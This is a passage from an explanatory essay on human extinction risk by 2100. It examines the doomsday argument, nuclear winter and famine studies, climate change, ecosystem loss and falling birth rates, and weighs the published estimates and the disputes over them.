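r = P / (P + F), and therefore F = P × (1 − r) / r

Let r be the fraction of humanity's total lifetime that has already passed. If the present is a random moment in that lifetime, r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.975. When r is 0.025, or 1/40, humanity's future is 39 times as long as its past. When r is 0.975, it is 1/39 as long. Taking the past as 200,000 years, Gott estimates with 95% confidence that humanity will last at least another 5,100 years and at most another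 7.8 million.

On the same assumption, the chance of extinction within the next F years is F / (P + F). For the next hundred years that is 0.05%, which is low and within the range of the limits from the survival record.

Counting births instead of years gives a much higher risk. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and about 132 million more are born each year. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses these figures to calculate an 80% chance that the last human will be born between 98 and 7,977 years from now. That leaves a 10% chance of an earlier end, so the risk over the next century is roughly 10%, some 200 times Gott's figure. The two estimates differ, even though the hazards are the same, because so many of the people who have ever lived were born recently. The argument gives no firm reason to count births instead of years.

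Gott has tested his rule on other things. On a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, he estimated a 50% chance that it would last between 2.67 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. In 1993 he predicted a range for how much longer each of 44 New York stage shows would run, and all 37 that had closed by 2001 did so within their ranges. He also applied the 95% version to the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. By 2007, Gott reported, the predictions had been correct in 94.55% of cases, with one still undecided.

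These are fair results, but the range, from 1/39 of the past to 39 times it, is so wide that it would rarely miss. They also concern large groups of cases picked at an arbitrary date. For any single case, people usually know more than its age. The physicist Carlton Caves gives the example of a stranger at her fiftieth birthday party. Gott's rule puts her remaining life between 1.28 and 1,950 years, and implies an even chance that she will reach 100. Anyone who knows how long people live can make a better estimate. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, grants that the rule has "a grain of truth" but rejects Gott's claim that it has universal predictive power. For humanity too, evidence about asteroids, other species and new weapons is more informative than our species' age.

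Scientific American summarises several other objections. It is unclear who should count as human, and including Neanderthals, or descendants so altered that they hardly resemble us, would change the answer. Someone using the method 1,000 years after the species began would also have badly underestimated its future, giving it at most another 39,000 years. A defender can reply that a 95% method is bound to fail the few people who live earliest, but that doesn't help us tell whether we are among them.

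The deepest disagreement is over what a person can infer from existing at all. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. A random person has a 1 in 200 billion chance of being the 117 billionth human if the total is smaller, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it is larger. Learning one's place in the order therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. But some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person is more likely to exist if more people ever live. On that view, existing favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, and the two effects cancel exactly.

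Even without the cancellation, the argument can only adjust an estimate that comes from somewhere else, so its result depends on that estimate. Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom*, a philosopher's critique of the usual formulations, discusses Bostrom's version, which starts with roughly equal probabilities for an early and a late end. In the example above, equal starting odds would make the smaller total about 99.9% likely, while a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 would make it about 50% likely.

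### The 17,000-year headlines

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that humans would probably be extinct within about 17,000 years. The figure comes from *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* (Bischoff, 2026), a mathematics column in Scientific American that explains the doomsday argument with current population figures. The News International's *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) wrongly presented the figure as the result of a new study.

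The column uses the birth version. There is a 95% chance that a random person is not among the first 5% of humans ever to be born. If that holds for people alive today, the 117 billion births so far are at least a twentieth of the total, so the total can't exceed 2.34 trillion. At about 130 million births a year, the remaining 2.22 trillion would take 17,100 years. The headline figure is the upper end of the range. On the same assumptions, there is an even chance that the last human will be born within about 900 years.

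K-News' *Математики назвали срок вымирания человечества* (2026), a Russian-language report from Kyrgyzstan, cited the column as its source but reversed the result, giving humanity a 95% chance of lasting another 17,000 years. Bischoff calculated a 95% chance that humanity will be gone by then.

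## Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Nuclear war was the first extinction scenario that scientists worked out in detail. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, the cold would ruin harvests around the world, and many more people would starve than die in the explosions. Researchers disagree about how much smoke would stay aloft, and therefore about how bad the famine would be, but few expect it to kill everyone.

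### From fallout to smoke

Early fears centred on radioactivity. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, the last people alive wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them. The evidence never gave much support to the fear that fallout would kill everyone. Governments exploded more than 400 megatons of nuclear weapons in the open air during the Cold War, and by one 2020 estimate the fallout has killed about 2.4 million people, but the average radiation dose worldwide stayed far below natural background levels. Fallout from a large war would cause many more cancers and birth defects, especially near the explosions, but it would not come close to causing human extinction.

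Brian Martin, an Australian researcher with a doctorate in physics, argued in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1982 that there was little or no scientific basis for the belief that nuclear war would kill everyone. He thought a major nuclear war might kill 400 to 450 million people directly, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere, and that famine and disease might kill several hundred million more. He also thought the belief was popular for reasons unrelated to evidence, since activists could use it to rouse people and others could use it as an excuse to do nothing.

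Martin's estimate left out the cooling caused by smoke, which soon dominated the debate. In the same year, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. In December 1983 the journal *Science* published two follow-up papers. In one, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, usually called TTAPS after their initials, calculated that the smoke could keep the interiors of continents well below freezing for months. They called this a nuclear winter.

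In the other paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 colleagues, including Sagan, considered how such a winter would affect living things. They concluded that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or lower, and that they could not rule out human extinction. Ehrlich explained that the group was thinking of scattered survivors who failed to rebuild their numbers and died out over decades or centuries. The biologists gave no probability, and their cautious claim depends on the fate of small groups, about which they knew little.

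The TTAPS calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or ocean heat. By 1986, models that included both had produced less cooling. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, judged that the original apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely improbable, though they still expected serious damage to harvests. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes the feud between Sagan and Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Sagan argued that even a successful first strike would be suicidal, because the cold would reach the attacker. Teller called Sagan a propagandist. He thought the uncertainties were too great to know whether the planet would cool, though he did not directly deny that it might.

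Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others used modern climate models. They found that smoke from a war with much of the existing arsenals could cool the planet by an average of 7 or 8°C, and that the effects would last about ten years, longer than researchers in the 1980s had thought. For human survival, the duration matters at least as much as how cold it gets, because people can live on stored food through one bad year but not several.

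### From smoke to famine

Soot is the part of smoke that absorbs the most sunlight. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can remain for years in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Sunlight heats the soot there, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher, and winds spread it around the world. The ground below receives less light and cools. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, and crops grow too slowly to ripen before the frost. Countries that normally export grain would then probably keep it.

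In 2022 Lili Xia and Robock, of Rutgers University, worked with Toon and seven other colleagues to estimate how soot from a nuclear war would affect food production. They considered six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. The five smaller amounts represent wars of different sizes between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. The team used a climate model to calculate changes in temperature, sunlight and rain, then fed these into a model of four staple crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and a model of sea fishing. They assumed that other crops would suffer the same average losses as the staples.

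They then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year, after stored food had run out. They assumed that each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to keep them alive and working, and that everyone else would get nothing and starve. The figures below are for a world of 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries studied, in which half the grain normally fed to animals goes to humans.

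| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Change in food available worldwide, year 2 | People without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | −6% | 926 million |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | India–Pakistan | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | US–Russia | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The headline results, more than 2 billion deaths after an India–Pakistan war and more than 5 billion after a US–Russia war, come from the last three rows. The team estimated 360 million direct deaths from the US–Russia war.

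In the row for 5 million tonnes of soot, food supplies rise by 14% because people eat grain that would have gone to animals, yet 255 million people starve because Xia and colleagues assumed that all international trade in food would stop. They estimate that ending trade would leave about 5% of the population, or roughly 350 million people, without enough food even if there were no war or cooling. So for the smaller wars, the death toll depends heavily on what governments do. If people ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

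Such perfect sharing is unrealistic, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food. But partial trade seems more likely than none, so the 2 billion figure is better read as what could happen if cooperation broke down than as a forecast. The US–Russia result depends less on how food is shared, because with supplies down by 77%, no way of sharing them would feed everybody. Ending household waste would reduce the number without food only from 5.3 to 5.1 billion.

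Xia and colleagues also left out most of what farmers might do, such as switching to hardier crops, planting new land or building greenhouses, as well as foods that need little light, such as mushrooms. These measures would save lives, though perhaps not quickly enough to help much in the second year. The study also omitted shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach crops through a damaged ozone layer, all of which would increase deaths. The researchers ran the climate model only once for every case except the smallest, and used a single crop model. When they compared that crop model with six others for the smallest case, it gave smaller losses than the average.

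### The dispute over soot

All these results depend on an assumed quantity of soot in the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, tried to calculate that quantity for a regional war by simulating the fires. They found that nearly all the soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain would soon remove it. In their climate model, this soot caused far less cooling than in earlier studies and no nuclear winter.

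Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the simulated district was a poor stand-in for a large city, and that Reisner's team had simulated only the first 40 minutes of fires that would burn for hours. Reisner's team ran further simulations and stood by its conclusion. In simulations by a group at Livermore in 2020, the smoke either disappeared within weeks with little effect or stayed up for years and cooled the planet much as Robock had found, depending on how intensely the group assumed the cities would burn.

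According to Ross, most of the literature agrees that large amounts of soot at high altitude would cause substantial global cooling, but studies conflict on whether the soot would get there. Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it higher and it circled the globe for months. This confirms part of the mechanism, but forests burn differently from cities, and the fires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. A war that sent up 150 million tonnes would produce more than 7,000 times as much.

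According to Ross, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly warned of severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He sides with the university researchers, and notes that the laboratories would benefit from a policy that treats nuclear weapons as usable. The laboratories do have an interest in the answer, but the 2020 Livermore study shows that their staff do not always reach the conclusion that suits their employer. Several leading university researchers have also campaigned against nuclear weapons. The dispute is about things that can be measured, such as what burning buildings give off, but few people have measured them.

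### The National Academies and the UN panel

In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review of the evidence. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not settle the argument. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out fallout, and did not estimate the outcome of any particular war. It proposed scenarios for future research that are all much smaller than those of the 1980s. They are smaller because arsenals have shrunk and because the committee thought a country would be more likely to use about half its weapons than all of them.

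The National Academies committee called scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", but found them much less able to predict how a war would unfold, how cities would burn, or how ecosystems and societies would respond. It noted that past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed, and that how quickly rain would remove the smoke is still a major unknown. These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next, so the committee concluded that different reasonable assumptions about the smoke can lead to vastly different outcomes for the same war.

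Its main recommendation was that several research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is sensible advice for planning, but assessing the risk of extinction also requires studying the extreme cases and having a rough idea of how likely they are.

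In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to carry out a wider review of the effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel will cover climate, radiation, agriculture, public health and the economy, over periods from days to decades. Abbasi, Ali and colleagues (2025) complain in *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, an editorial by medical journal editors, that France, the United Kingdom and Russia opposed the resolution. They add that the last such UN report dates from 1989.

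The panel consulted governments and campaign groups in New York on 30 April 2026 (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event to the NPT Review Conference*, 2026), and UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists a further session in Geneva on 14 September. The panel has not yet published its findings. Its co-deputy chair, Tomonaga, a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bombing, told reporters that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. His wish to prevent a war is understandable, but the published science does not support that conclusion, and the panel's report will be more credible if its findings are based on the evidence.

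### Why most analysts stop short of extinction

In the worst result from Xia and colleagues, 5.3 billion of 6.7 billion people have no food, and about 1.4 billion still do. Subtracting all 360 million direct deaths from the 1.4 billion, on the extreme assumption that everyone killed would otherwise have been fed, leaves about one billion people alive. That is 200,000 times the 2022 tournament's threshold for extinction.

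The survivors would also be spread unevenly, which would help the species survive. The cold is worst in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the food available falls by about 99% in China, Russia, the United States and France, but by about 65% in India. In the Southern Hemisphere the oceans moderate the temperature, and some places might cool by only 2 or 3°C. Australia does best of the large countries, because wheat would supply nearly half its calories once trade stopped, and simulated wheat yields there stay about the same or rise. New Zealand also suffers less than most. Xia and colleagues expect both countries to receive many refugees.

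A war between India and Pakistan that produces 27 million tonnes of soot has a similar pattern of effects in the model. Crop production falls by more than half across much of the north, thousands of kilometres from the fighting. Low-latitude countries, including India and Pakistan, lose less than a tenth of their crops to the cold. India and Pakistan would also suffer the destruction of the war itself, which the model leaves out.

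Johannes Kattan argued in a 2022 article in the *Intergenerational Justice Review* that nuclear war would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because its effects would be uneven. A war would mostly strike the countries fighting it, and could spare South America, Africa and Australia from direct attack. People who fish or herd animals would lose less of their food than people who depend on grain, though Xia and colleagues found that sea fish provide too few calories to make up for the global food shortfall. Kattan also points out that the nuclear winter modellers do not predict extinction, and that one of them, Robock, has said he does not expect it.

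Kattan adds that one disaster can weaken other dangers, for instance by reducing pollution. He thinks people tend to confuse the end of their own world with the end of humanity, since most readers in Europe and North America would probably die in a large war. In his view, exaggeration damages the credibility of those who warn about nuclear weapons and can lead people to give up. The prospect of billions of deaths is reason enough to prevent a nuclear war, whether or not anyone would survive.

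### Why extinction is hard to exclude

Estimates of the deaths a nuclear war would cause call for caution because researchers have been able to check so little. Toon, who has worked on the problem since TTAPS, spoke about it at Stanford University in October 2026. In the announcement, CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), he says that blasts could kill hundreds of millions of people, and suggests that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, approaching the population of the planet. He compares the smoke with the aftermath of the dinosaur-killing asteroid, a similar but more extreme shock that wiped out about 75% of known species. He says that thousands of scientific papers deal with the extinction of the dinosaurs but only tens with what might happen to humans after a nuclear war, and that no US federal agency has set up a research programme on the subject.

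The comparison shows that darkness and cold can destroy species on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence about humans, who can store food, burn fuel, fish and move. Toon's point about neglect is harder to answer, because a reassuring result from a handful of models, with one run for most cases, may contain errors that nobody has looked for.

Australia's apparent safety also depends on how one crop model treats one crop, and on whether farmers there can still get the fuel, fertiliser and spare parts they now import. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures far from any explosion, because food, water, power and finance are so closely linked. Such failures could turn a food shortage into a collapse, though subsistence farmers and fishers would again suffer least.

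The cold could also outlast the smoke. The oceans cool and warm slowly, so some effects might persist for decades, and the National Academies committee mentions that extra snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. Studies of the oceans' response have relied on a single model, so this possibility is poorly understood. People lived through the last ice age, when the planet was about 5°C colder than today, but they had always lived in a cold world and had the skills for it. A modern population would have to learn those skills within a few years, while short of food.

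Perhaps the most plausible route to extinction is a second disaster, such as an epidemic among the weakened survivors, which none of the famine studies covers. The studies also do not cover future arsenals. These could be larger or smaller than today's roughly 12,200 weapons, and any estimate up to 2100 has to allow for that.

Any estimate of the extinction risk has to start with the chance of a war. Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, personally estimates the chance of a nuclear war at 0.5% a year, which comes to about 31% over the 74 years to 2100. If one such war in 1,000 ended the species, the risk of extinction would be about 0.03%, and if one in 100 did, it would be about 0.3%. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave medians below 1%. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission ranks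 nuclear war among the gravest threats to health this century. One in 100 looks too high for famine alone, because the evidence on soot and harvests indicates that a billion people would probably still have food. Most of the remaining risk lies in what would happen to them afterwards, which that evidence covers much less.

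## Climate change, ecological damage and falling birth rates

Climate change, the loss of species and falling birth rates act over decades or centuries, whereas a nuclear winter would empty the world's food stores within a year or two. Governments, farmers and families therefore have time to respond to these slower changes, and would probably get more than one attempt even if they respond late or badly.

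### How hot it could get

Warming by 2100 depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate reacts. In *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), John Halstead judged that the policies of the time would most likely lead to 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures. He put the chance of 4°C at about 5% and the chance of 6°C well below 1%, though 6°C had once seemed to have a chance above 10%. He wrote the report as research for *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill.

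*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper that urges scientists to study much worse outcomes, gives a similar range. It estimates warming by 2100 at 2.1 to 3.9°C on the world's course at the time, and at 1.7 to 2.6°C if governments kept all their pledges. The two sides therefore disagree less about the likely temperatures than about the unlikely ones and how both would affect people.

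Some of the uncertainty concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Kemp and colleagues also cite an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. That looks too high, because the likely range covers at least two-thirds of the probability, and an even split of the rest would leave at most about 17% for everything above 4°C. But they are right that high values are harder to rule out than low ones, so even a good emissions forecast cannot exclude extreme warming.

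Halstead considers an extreme case in which people burn all the coal, oil and gas they could recover. Warming would then most likely reach 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. He thinks burning that much would require both big advances in coal mining and a sharp slowdown in clean energy, a combination he finds hard to imagine.

In one simple model, the low clouds that shade parts of the oceans break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million, adding about 8°C to the 5°C of warming that had already occurred in the model. The concentration was 415 parts per million when Halstead wrote. He thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, but finds it difficult to construct a realistic path to 1,200. Kemp and colleagues think the concentration could come close to that level by 2100. They accept that such effects are largely speculative, and argue that this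 is a reason to study them sooner.

### Why warming alone is unlikely to end the species

Ord, MacAskill and Halstead all conclude that the direct effects of warming are very unlikely to cause extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at 1 in 1,000, because he did not expect warming to make the whole Earth uninhabitable. MacAskill expects warming of 7 to 10°C to do enormous harm to poor farming countries in the tropics, but finds it "hard to see" how even this could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*).

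The most dramatic route to extinction would be a runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate. According to Halstead, in models one starts only at 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide or higher, more than the recoverable fossil fuels could produce. The IPCC said in 2009 that human activity had virtually no chance of causing it. Halstead struggled to get the risk of extinction from this and other direct routes above 1 in 100,000, over all time and not just this century.

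Food is a more realistic worry. In the full report, What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), Halstead expects the world to produce more food at 4°C of warming than it does today, because better seeds, irrigation and fertiliser should raise harvests by more than the heat reduces them. At 6°C, the few available studies suggest the heat would cut yields by 20 to 50%, but he thinks total harvests would probably still exceed today's, provided society had not stagnated or collapsed for some other reason.

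He found no study of how much warming would end farming altogether, so he made his own rough calculation. Most staple crops die after a few days above a threshold somewhere between 42 and 47°C, and he used 40°C to be cautious. He then estimated how much global warming it would take for hot and cold places in five regions, which grow 70% of the world's cereals, to each exceed 40°C for about eight months of the year, leaving too little time to grow most crops.

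| Global warming needed to end most farming | Places |
|---|---|
| 9 to 11°C | Kochi and New Delhi (India), Málaga (Spain), Houston (US), Guangzhou (China) |
| 15°C | Calgary (Canada) |
| 20°C | Edinburgh (UK), Moscow (Russia) |
| 30 to 31°C | Yakutsk (Russia), Shenyang (China) |

Even the 13°C of warming that might follow a loss of cloud would leave the places in the lower three rows able to grow food. But farmers would have trouble long before these thresholds. Summer temperatures would reach the lethal limit after only 3°C of local warming in Guangzhou and 5°C in Houston, so farmers there would have to grow crops in the cooler months. The calculation also leaves out drought, pests, soil quality and the effect of heat on farm workers. One study that Halstead cites found that at 8°C, farm labour in the tropics would become all but impossible if people neither moved nor adapted. Halstead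 expects his thresholds to be within 6°C of the truth. That is a wide margin, but they would have to be off by much more for farming to become impossible everywhere.

Warming does not block sunlight from crops, as smoke from a nuclear war would. It also makes more land in Canada and Russia suitable for farming, although many people would have to move there or buy food grown there. According to a comment in the online discussion *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, a 2023 study by Richards and colleagues estimated that 8 to 12°C or more of warming by 2100 would starve about six billion people. The commenter thinks this figure is far too high because the study assumed that the area of farmland would stay the same. Even if the figure were right, about two billion people would survive.

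### What past climates can tell us

Humans and their ancestors have lived through large changes in climate. Besides the last ice age, *Homo sapiens* has survived a period about 1°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Earlier members of the human line lived in Africa when the planet was 2.5 to 4°C warmer. About 56 million years ago, the planet was about 17°C warmer, and Halstead describes the ecological effects as surprisingly mild. He finds no link between warm periods and ecological disaster in the past 145 million years.

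The journalist Mark Lynas was much more pessimistic in *Our Final Warning* (2020), where he wrote that 6°C of warming would put the survival of the human species in danger. He relied partly on older evidence from the end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, when huge volcanic eruptions heated the planet and most species died out. Luke Kemp, the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, considers Lynas's assessment the most compelling one published. Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis which found that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction even without the other damage people do to nature.

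The disagreement is partly about why the older warm periods were so much deadlier. Halstead favours the theory of geologist Paul Wignall, who blames Pangea, the supercontinent that then contained nearly all the land. Its vast interior got little rain, and rain is one of the main ways carbon dioxide leaves the air. The eruptions also released toxic metals and other gases that cars and power stations would not emit on that scale. Halstead accepts that the explanation is uncertain, and that the planet has probably never warmed by 4°C in a century from a starting point like today's.

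Neither reading is enough to determine whether humans would go extinct. Baum's objection to the survival record applies here too, since our ancestors did not depend on farming as we do. But a mass extinction means the loss of about three-quarters of species, usually over many thousands of years, and humans are unlikely to be among them because they live in nearly every climate and can store food.

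### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Kemp and colleagues argue that climate change could be catastrophic and that few people have examined how, but they do not estimate the probability of extinction. One review of research on climate and health found that only 189 of 2,143 papers (9%) had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of wider crises such as famine, migration and conflict. Kemp adds that fewer than 10% of the temperature rises mentioned in IPCC reports are 3°C or higher, although more than 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a survey by the journal *Nature* expected at least that much warming this century.

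Much of their concern is about indirect effects. They argue that climate change has contributed to the fall of earlier societies and could help to start wars or spread disease. It could also strain many systems at once, so that a bad harvest becomes a financial and political crisis. They cite a study of the four regions that grow 87% of the world's maize, in which the chance of losses above 10% rises from 7% a year at 2°C of warming to 86% a year at 4°C. Halstead replies that such shocks would strike a world with much larger harvests. That may be true on average, but people can still starve in a bad year if exporting countries keep their grain.

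Warming could also make it harder to recover from another disaster, which the paper calls a latent risk. In an extreme example, governments might cool the planet with sunlight-blocking particles in the upper atmosphere, which they would have to keep replacing. If a war or pandemic stopped the programme, decades of postponed warming would arrive within a few years. Kemp has written a fictional account in which such a failure, a nuclear war and several epidemics lead to extinction. He offers it as an illustration and does not estimate its probability.

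Kemp also objects that Ord and MacAskill answered an easier question than the one they had been asked. Ord considered whether any of the Earth would remain habitable, and MacAskill considered whether large-scale farming would remain possible. A society could collapse even if both were true. This is a good objection to MacAskill's conclusion about collapse, but habitability matters much more for extinction, since a few surviving farming communities would be enough to continue the species. Kemp says nobody knows whether ecological damage could spiral into extinction, and he thinks no single hazard is likely to cause it directly.

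Two months after *Climate Endgame* appeared, the same journal published a critical letter by Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that researchers should study the worst cases but denied that researchers neglect them. By their count, about half of the scenario mentions in the impacts volumes of recent IPCC reports refer to the highest-emission scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible. They regarded 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 as a more plausible high-end range, with economic damage of roughly 2 to 15% of world output.

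They also objected to the scenario behind Kemp and colleagues' estimate that about two billion people would live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today. The scenario assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy, and the estimate would be lower without those assumptions.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe, because a scenario describes only emissions. They also said that studies ending at 2100 leave out later warming. Both sides are partly right, because scientists have often used extreme emissions as an input to their models but have seldom traced the consequences as far as famine or war. Warming after 2100 matters for the long-term future, but it does not affect the chance of extinction by 2100.

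Halstead tried to estimate the indirect risk from climate change. He thinks the most likely route is that failed harvests lead to civil conflict and then to war between states, most plausibly between India and Pakistan or India and China. His best guess is that these indirect effects add about a 1 in 100,000 risk of existential catastrophe, and he could not get the estimate above 1 in 1,000. He warns that such models can give a false impression of precision.

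Rohlfing's estimate implies a 31% chance of nuclear war by 2100. If warming made war a tenth more likely, that chance would rise by about 3 percentage points. If one such war in 1,000 caused human extinction, the extra risk would be about 0.003%, or 1 in 32,000. If one in 100 did, it would be 1 in 3,200. Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right figure, but warming would have to make war far more likely, or war would have to be far deadlier than assumed here, to bring the extra risk near 1%.

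### Damage to ecosystems

Land clearing, hunting and pollution also damage ecosystems. Some scientists fear that species loss could make ecosystems fail, and farming with them, since crops depend on insects, soil organisms and clean water. Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, doubt that biodiversity loss by itself threatens the human species. They point to growing scepticism about the evidence for such a link, and think civilisation would survive except in very unlikely circumstances, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity.

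They worry more about connected stresses. They regard climate change, disruption of the water cycle and ocean acidification as threats to civilisation, especially where one change reinforces another, as when warming thaws frozen ground, which then releases more greenhouse gas. Stresses can also combine in unexpected ways that no single policy or technology can easily deal with. The two researchers conclude that scientific ignorance is the greatest source of existential risk.

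Halstead agrees that the direct risk is small. By his figures, about 1% of species have died out since 1500. Losing the 75% that defines a mass extinction would take 37,500 years at that average rate, or 18,000 years at the faster rate since 1980. If many of the species now under threat also disappear, he thinks 1,000 to 3,000 years is more plausible. He adds that most recorded extinctions have happened on islands, and that countries that have altered their original ecosystems the most tend to be richer. Kareiva was one of the report's reviewers, so his agreement with Halstead is not entirely independent.

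These timescales are reassuring about 2100, but a species can become too rare to pollinate crops or control pests long before it goes extinct. The wildlife populations that conservationists monitor have shrunk by an average of 68% since 1970, and biologists have assessed only a fraction of all species, so the recorded losses are too low. A serious local failure of pollination or fisheries is therefore much more likely than a mass extinction. But the main cereals, wheat, rice and maize, do not need insects to pollinate them, and it is hard to see how such failures could leave everyone in the world without enough to eat.

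### Falling birth rates

Fears of environmental collapse have sometimes focused on overpopulation. Burgess and colleagues note that exaggerated predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Some writers now worry that there will be too few people. The British palaeontologist Henry Gee predicted in *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* (2025) that humans will be extinct within 10,000 years.

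The demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) summarise Gee's reasons in *Human Extinction*. Women have more freedom and better contraception, and children cost more to raise. Humans also have little genetic diversity, eat a narrow range of plants and face a changing climate. Of the many human-like species, only ours is left. Gee thinks our species reached its peak in the 1960s.

Swanson and Tayman agree with him about the outcome but expect it much sooner, by 2394. They used the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44, which fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, from 0.197 to 0.183. Their projection assumes that the ratio will fall by another 7.5% every five years, without end, and that death rates at each age will stay as they are. After n five-year steps, the ratio is

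0.183 × 0.925^n

and the population follows from it.

| Year | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion |
| 2074 | 7.57 billion |
| 2124 | 2.77 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 16.7 million |
| 2274 | 273,000 |
| 2324 | 1,694 |
| 2394 | 0 |

The arithmetic is sound, but the projection makes the extreme assumption that the change over a single five-year period, which included the COVID-19 pandemic, will continue for nearly four centuries. By 2109 the ratio would be about a quarter of today's. If the number of children per woman fell in proportion, the world average would drop from about 2.25 to 0.6, lower than in almost any country now. By 2299, there would be roughly one child for every 30 women. Swanson and Tayman acknowledge that their projection does not account for uncertainty and call for further work on other paths.

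They also considered what would happen if births had stopped in 2024. About 484 million people would still be alive in 2104, all around 80 or older, and the last would die by 2134. Humans would be extinct in the wider sense decades earlier, once nobody could have children. The two demographers think an end to births is unlikely in our lifetimes, but they mention falling sperm counts as a reason not to dismiss it. Some researchers suspect that hormone-disrupting chemicals reduce fertility, but there is no good evidence that these chemicals or falling sperm counts are leading towards universal infertility.

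It is more realistic to suppose that birth rates settle below replacement level, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population steady. If women have F children on average and a generation lasts 30 years, a population that starts at P will be, after t years, about

P × (F / 2.1)^(t/30)

The UN's central projection for 2100 is 10.3 billion people and an average of 1.84 children per woman. The table shows how long that population would take to fall to one billion, and then to 5,000, the 2022 tournament's threshold for extinction.

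| Children per woman, held constant | Change per generation | Years after 2100 to reach 1 billion | Years after 2100 to reach 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | −12% | 530 | 3,300 |
| 1.5 | −29% | 210 | 1,300 |
| 1.0 | −52% | 90 | 590 |
| 0.7 | −67% | 60 | 400 |

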